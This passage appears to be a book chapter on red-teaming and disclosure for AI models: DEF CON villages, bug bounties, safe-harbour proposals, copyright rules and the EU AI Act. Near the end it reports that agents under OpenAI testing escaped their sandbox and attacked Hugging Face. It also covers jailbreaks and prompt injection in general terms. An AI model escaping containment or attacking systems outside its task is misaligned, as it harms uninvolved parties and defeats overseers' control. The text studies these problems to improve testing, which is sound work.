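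Cattell argues that nobody can properly red team a public model without a clear description of what it is supposed to do, and model cards rarely provide one. Companies and governments use "red teaming" for something closer to evaluation, which means running prepared tests for known problems and reporting the scores. A red team is supposed to find unknown problems. Even the largest companies can't cover every possible input, so a small team inside a company or a government will always miss something. Cattell had already complained in 2024, in an abstract summarised by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, that some "AI red teamers" were protecting brands by making it harder for models to say bad things, while others were testing for bias.

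His remedy is to adapt the disclosure programmes that software companies already use. Vendors would state what a model is for, researchers would report flaws with statistical evidence, and everyone would accept that the evaluations themselves could be wrong. He wants any break to be expensive and short-lived, but doesn't expect models to become unbreakable.

Chowdhury takes a more favourable view of public events. She told ITPro Today that they bring in a wider range of people than a professional red team. The 2023 results partly support her, because ordinary conversational mistakes were as revealing as technical tricks. CyberScoop also quoted Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who found that the models stated false information more confidently in German than in English, which an English-speaking security team could easily miss.

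The two positions are closer than the chapter's title suggests. Cattell criticised the idea that collecting successful attacks makes a system secure, but he still wanted crowds to take part. He wrote that participants in 2024 produced better evaluations for security topics than the existing ones. He gave no measurements to support this, but the flaw reports show that at least some newcomers could learn to provide the evidence he wanted.

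The second *Almanack* continued the criticism. In announcing it, University of Chicago Harris (2026) called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and proposed that trusted non-governmental bodies write better ones.

### Contests in which AI looks for the bugs

DEF CON also hosted the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA. Unlike the AI Village's challenges, in which people looked for faults in AI models, this competition had teams build AI systems to find and repair faults in ordinary software.

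In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found a real bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed it in less than a week. The organisers didn't disclose how many flaws they had planted, so outsiders couldn't calculate a success rate.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) held its final at DEF CON in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the competing systems found 54 of 70 known flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also discovered 18 real flaws, and each successful task cost about $152. Team Atlanta won. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the systems as available open source.

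These are good results for software security, but they don't show whether an AI model gives safe or accurate answers. The contest was also easier to score because a patch either stops a planted flaw or doesn't. In 2023, graders could disagree about how to judge a sentence about doctors.

### The AI Village in 2025 and 2026

Before the 2025 conference, AI Village declared that "AI red teaming is broken" and planned a third challenge in which participants would test the evaluations instead of the models. An evaluation is a set of inputs combined with code that checks the model's answers. In 2024, the organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, but they found that faulty ones could give false assurances. For the 2025 challenge, they offered bounties to people who could show that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong.

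This was a sensible next step, since a flaw in a popular evaluation could mislead everyone who relies on it. But there seem to be no published results. The village promised on its website that the challenge would run online "in about a month", and a later programme page by AI Village lists it without any outcome.

By August 2026, the village had shifted its focus to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing code or using websites. AI Village lists a contest called HalCTF, in which participants could attack the targets only through an agent they built. In a contest for beginners, participants gave AI models the tools to play Pokémon. The village also held live deepfake demonstrations and showed 34 research posters, many about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent processes, such as product descriptions or phone calls. One poster was about improving red-teaming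 reports, and another measured how often people approve an agent's actions without checking them.

The programme lists no crowd test of the companies' models like the one in 2023, but security staff from Google and Anthropic still joined the village's keynote panel. AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026) describes the panel as a discussion of how to release models that can help both attackers and defenders.

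Large public tests have continued elsewhere. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran an online contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Every model failed many times on every kind of behaviour tested. Participants weren't limited to 50 minutes at a borrowed laptop, and the organisers published how often attacks succeeded against different models, which the 2023 agreements had prevented. Smaller events can test for problems that DEF CON attendees would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a government event with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. Its first round tested for stereotypes in regional languages, and the latest tested whether AI applications leak data.

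Researchers who find a flaw outside such events still have trouble reporting it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared information with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. A person who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each of them.

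Longpre and colleagues, including several people from the 2024 challenge, built a form that can send one report to several companies and databases. They consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form asks for details that the companies need to reproduce a problem, such as the model's version and how the user accessed it. It addresses one of the village's main complaints, that companies couldn't easily use what participants found, but the companies still have to act on the reports.

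## What the villages have in common and what would carry over to AI testing

All five villages let outsiders look for flaws. They differ in who supplies the product, who decides when a flaw becomes public and who can make the manufacturer repair it.

| | Voting | Cars | Medical devices | Aerospace | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the product | Organisers, mostly second-hand | Organisers, carmakers and sponsors | Manufacturers; some visitors bring their own | Volunteers with retired parts; the military | AI companies in 2023; the Allen Institute in 2024 |
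| Who may test | Anyone attending | Anyone attending | Anyone who takes the pledge | Anyone for most exhibits; selected teams for the F-15 unit and the satellite | Anyone attending |
| Who controls publication | Organisers and participants | Organisers, who set the contest puzzles | The manufacturer, through its disclosure policy | Researchers for their own work; the Air Force for its tests | Organisers, after an agreed six-month wait in 2023 |
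| Who can compel a fix | Nobody directly; the Election Assistance Commission and states can withdraw approval | The road safety regulator, through a recall | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for civil aircraft; the Air Force for its own | No specialised US regulator; the European Commission since August 2026 |
| How long a fix takes | Often years | 18 months for the Jeep, which researchers hacked outside the village | About four months for CareLink | Some F-15 flaws remained after nine months | Unknown for the models |
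| Public record of fixes | Virginia withdrew machines; no list of repairs | None for flaws found there | Four flaws in CareLink | None in detail | A changed model card in 2024 |

### Why some manufacturers cooperated

One explanation for the medical village's good relations with manufacturers is that the FDA can keep a device off the market. The best evidence is that the number of devices at the village jumped in 2019, after the FDA publicly asked companies to take part. The organisers had been promising a high-trust setting since 2017, so a change in their terms probably doesn't explain the jump.

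A regulator's power helps researchers only if the regulator uses it to help them. The FAA can ground an airliner, but it accepted Boeing's assessment of the 787 and kept the details secret. A regulator's power also isn't always necessary. AI companies had no specialised US regulator in 2023, but they still supplied their models once the White House backed the event.

The other explanation is the organisers' terms. The device lab lets each manufacturer's policy govern publication, whereas the Voting Village's organisers published when they were ready and named every company. Three voting machine makers that never joined the village on its terms brought equipment to their industry's invitation-only forum in 2023. Their regulator had gained no obvious new power over them, so the forum's terms are a more likely reason than regulation. But five years had also passed since the 2018 dispute, and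 ES&S had adopted a disclosure policy by then.

Carmakers probably came to the Car Hacking Village because they risked less. Most visitors worked on scrap parts and prepared puzzles, so a company that lent a car was unlikely to read about a new flaw in it the next morning. Strict terms can't explain why carmakers came, because visitors are as anonymous there as they are at the Voting Village.

Both the regulator's power and the organisers' terms probably matter, but five villages aren't enough to show how much each contributes, because the industries differ in too many other ways. For example, the officials who buy voting machines have to defend an election result in public, unlike hospitals buying pumps.

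Cooperation also doesn't guarantee repairs. The car village has no recorded repairs, while Virginia withdrew voting machines after the voting village, which manufacturers disliked. An AI company that lends its model to an event may deserve some credit for openness, but lending it is weak evidence that the company will fix the problems people find.

### Access to hosted models

The Voting Village could go ahead without the manufacturers' cooperation because anyone could buy a used machine. But companies run most of the strongest AI models on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so a tester needs an account, which the company can close. Anyone can download an open model, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, and test it without asking permission, but the results may not apply to the models most people use.

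*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this discourages independent research. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without giving warning or a reason, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

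Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Most of these protections did not cover testing whether a model would produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises:

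- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue a good-faith researcher who followed its disclosure policy, which would usually mean keeping a flaw confidential for about 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend accounts used for this research, and would restore them after a fair appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

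Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals will call themselves researchers by saying that protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. This defends the legal promise well, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It works less well for the technical promise, because an account holder may already have the dangerous answer by the time an appeals panel decides that they were not a researcher.

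Approving researchers beforehand reduces this risk, but if companies work with only a few universities, well-connected people will get access and others won't, which is the favouritism the proposal tries to prevent. It is also unclear how many researchers had given up because of their fears, since the evidence came from informal discussions among people who already did this work.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI testers, and to support those testers if somebody else does.

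HackerOne's voluntary promise fills a gap in US government policy. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* explains that in 2022 the Justice Department stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research, but that its policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, for instance, may not be doing security research.

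CyberScoop also describes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This rule is sensible for a website flaw, where one demonstration is enough, but it fits AI models badly because measuring a failure rate can take hundreds of attempts.

### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201, the copyright rule that once put people who opened voting machines at legal risk, turned out to be a smaller problem for AI testers. In the 2024 review, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias, discrimination and other harmful output. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. Groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that it had no real limits and could encourage piracy.

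The Register of Copyrights thought that the research was probably lawful but recommended refusing the exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. She went through the barriers they had described:

1. **Accounts.** A suspended researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. Most district courts don't treat that as bypassing a lock, even if it breaks the company's terms.
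2. **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher can usually stay within them by waiting.
3. **Safeguards in the model.** A filter or extra training may stop some answers, but a nearly endless variety of prompts still gets through. The Register therefore did not consider a safeguard to be a lock on a copyrighted work, or a jailbreak prompt to be a way of breaking one.

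She concluded that the researchers' real difficulty was the companies' control over their own systems. The petitioners' proposed wording would not have helped with this, since it covered someone else's system only if the operator had authorised the research, in which case the researcher wouldn't need an exemption. An official at the Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on whether the research was worthwhile.

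The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called this a partial win. Its allies at the Hacking Policy Council had helped make the researchers' case. If a company threatens a tester under section 1201, the tester can now cite the Register's reasoning. But the Register did not grant an exemption, and a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias could still be liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the companies' contracts also still apply.

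A copyright exemption can't protect AI testers the way the 2015 exemption protected people with second-hand machines, because it can't force a company to keep a tester's account open.

### Failures that come and go

A company that pays for reports of AI failures has to decide how often a failure must happen before it counts. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers attacks in which text from an outsider, such as instructions hidden on a web page, takes over another user's AI agent. To qualify, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

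A researcher can test this with a fairly small experiment. If an attack works half the time, the chance of 15 or more successes in 20 independent attempts is only about 2%, so 15 successes are good evidence that the attack meets the threshold, as long as the researcher reports all 20 attempts.

The threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works only 10% of the time doesn't qualify, yet a criminal who tries it on 50 people has more than a 99% chance of taking over at least one agent. A better rule would account for how easily an attacker can try again and how much damage one success would do. OpenAI can still reward other flaws case by case.

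Repairs to AI models are also harder to confirm. A county can check that a scanner has a new version of its software, but an AI company often repairs a model by training it further, which can change other behaviour unintentionally. Later training may also bring the old failure back, so the company has to repeat the test on every new version. Three hundred attempts without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, since a model that failed 1% of the time would pass that test only about 5% of the time.

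The company could also train the model to answer the reported questions correctly without fixing the general problem. To catch this, testers should hold back some questions until after the repair. The extra work is worthwhile because repairs can fail, as the Air Force's second test of the F-15 equipment showed.

Researchers can't always repeat a test on a hosted AI model, because the model may not exist a year later. In the copyright review, academics complained that companies changed or withdrew models while people were still studying them. This is less of a problem with an old M650 ballot scanner, which behaves much the same from one day to the next. AI companies could solve part of the problem by keeping each tested version available to researchers until the dispute over a reported flaw is over.

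### One flaw in several models

After the Jeep recall, the US road safety regulator checked radios from the same supplier in other carmakers' vehicles. AI models can share a weakness even without a common supplier, because companies train them in similar ways on similar text. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text developed on open models could also get past the safeguards of closed commercial ones.

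Coordinated disclosure is more difficult when the same attack works on several companies' systems. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes after it has fixed the flaw, attackers can use the same attack on all the others. If the researcher waits for every company to fix it, the slowest one determines when the public finds out.

A 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers and cover more than security. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. The reporting form that Longpre and others built in 2026 carries out part of this plan.

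CERT/CC already does this for ordinary software flaws, which is a good precedent. But a central collection of unrepaired AI flaws would be very attractive to attackers. Competing companies may also disagree about whether they share a flaw, especially when the same attack works 60% of the time on one model and 5% on another. Someone would have to set a common deadline for publication, which even the medical village hasn't managed.

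### Findings too dangerous to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

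Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. It also let other cryptographers check the work.

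The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. The weakness is in the mathematics, so no single manufacturer can repair it, and organisations everywhere have to switch to different methods. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, expect their own switch to last into the first half of 2027. Publishing a working attack now could expose everyone who takes longer.

Matt Blaze's argument that foreign adversaries can buy voting machines on eBay partly applies here. Two companies made these discoveries separately, so a third could do the same, and laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, according to the joint statement. Secrecy may therefore not last long, but it is still worth having if it gives defenders even a few extra months and they use that time.

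It also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. Governments that have seen the evidence can check that assurance privately. This is more than outsiders had in some earlier disputes, but it requires a lot of trust.

An open event could not have handled a discovery like this. The Voting Village couldn't keep the Shelby County voter records from a reporter, and a participant who found an attack on internet cryptography at a crowded table would have a much harder time keeping it secret.

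AI companies already use invited testers for biological weapons risks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The money goes to people who find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all of OpenAI's biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

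These restrictions are reasonable for the prompts themselves but harder to justify for basic results, such as how many universal jailbreaks people found and how many OpenAI has since blocked. OpenAI could publish those numbers without helping anyone make a weapon. The medical device village's figures have a similar gap.

### More reports than people can handle

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of security research. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September, but only 15 fixes.

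Comparing 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 findings makes the programme look worse than it is, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Poireault (2026) reported this criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the reviewed findings, compared with about 0.6% of all findings.

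That is still low, but the ledger leaves out some of the work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without reporting them there. The real number of fixes is probably higher, but outsiders can't measure it.

Anthropic says its main bottleneck is the number of people who can check findings. Its new scanning service for open-source projects may move some of this work to the volunteers who maintain them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Checking false reports takes time that volunteers could spend fixing real flaws.

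An AI village would run into this problem quickly. The 2024 panel already had trouble with mass-produced jailbreaks, before contest teams brought their own AI agents. An event that attracts ten times as many testers needs more people to judge the reports. Otherwise it should limit how many reports each team can submit, or pay for thorough evidence instead of volume. The company's engineers also need to set aside time after the conference, since few repairs will be finished before it ends.

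### Agents that leave the test

Unlike a voting machine on a table, an AI agent being tested can act on other computers, sometimes outside the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

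Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment. The rules for ordinary security research are written for researchers who choose a target and can be held responsible for that choice. Organisers who test agents have to prevent them from reaching anyone else's systems, watch what they do and be able to stop them quickly. The satellite contest is a better model for this than the AI Village's rows of laptops, because its organisers isolated the target and reviewed commands before sending them.

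The investigation that followed is a good example of an invited test. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another one.
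- The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR could indicate whether it had removed anything important.
- METR accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

No outsider could have obtained those records without OpenAI's help. The company also invited the team back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps. The team learned far more than any member of the public could have by testing the finished product.

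But the arrangement also put pressure on the investigators. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its openness about this makes the findings easier to trust, but a company shouldn't be able to choose which parts of a serious incident outsiders examine. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they considered often unreliable.

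METR has since argued for deeper independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be expensive and would expose trade secrets, so companies are unlikely to offer it often unless required to.

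### What governments provide

The European Union has come closest to giving AI a regulator like the FDA. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Companies that sign must assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, keep monitoring it afterwards and report to the EU's AI Office.

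Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reported that the final code also kept a requirement for independent external evaluation, despite earlier discussions about dropping it. Industry critics had objected to a draft that would have given evaluators generous time, computing budgets and unrestricted access. They said this went well beyond the normal practice of letting selected assessors in under strict confidentiality rules. Their security concern was reasonable, but an evaluator with too little time or access can give a company a clean result that means very little.

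The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough skilled people to do this. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have the extra duties, so most AI products would still depend on other kinds of testing.

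Government AI institutes can also test models without the power to regulate them. The drafters praised the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting leading experts even though it has no regulations to enforce. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models. The companies said the researchers found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and ways to attack them. But an institute without legal powers still needs the company's permission, as METR did.

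### Open, invited or staged tests

Open tests are best for failures that ordinary users might run into, such as invented facts, bias and unsafe advice. A large crowd brings languages and experience that a company's own team lacks, and the company can't exclude its critics. Participants can also test the same product the public uses. But the organisers need accounts that the company won't suspend, a complete record of every attempt and enough people to judge the reports.

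Invited tests are clearly better for testing dangerous abilities. Their testers can work in a sealed environment, see the model's internal records and keep a weapon recipe or an attack on cryptography out of public view. Their weakness is that the company usually chooses the testers and the questions. The election industry's forum, for instance, appears to have excluded two of the field's most successful researchers.

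A staged test combines the two, as the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service did with its public websites and its more sensitive systems. AI companies have begun to stage access to their models in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic sorted its programmes for security defenders into three levels of access in October.

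For testing a new model, the stages could go like this:

1. Before release, government institutes and independent evaluators look for dangerous abilities in a sealed environment.
2. The company repairs what they find, and the evaluators test it again with questions that the company hasn't seen.
3. After release, anyone can test the model for ordinary failures under a safe harbour, and reports need statistical evidence.
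4. After a fixed period, the company publishes how many flaws people reported, how serious they were and how many it has repaired. Only the details of dangerous methods stay secret.

This would take more work than a weekend village at DEF CON, and the public could still run into ordinary failures before the open test finds them. A small developer might struggle to pay for the early stages, although a model with no dangerous abilities could skip most of them.

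The harder problem is deciding which findings are too dangerous to publish. A company has a reason to claim that an embarrassing flaw is too dangerous to disclose, and under a private agreement nobody outside would know. An independent body with access to the evidence should therefore make the decision, with a set date for reviewing each finding kept secret. The AI Office could do this in Europe if it had the staff. In the United States, a government institute could do it only if companies agreed to accept its decisions or Congress gave it the power to impose them.
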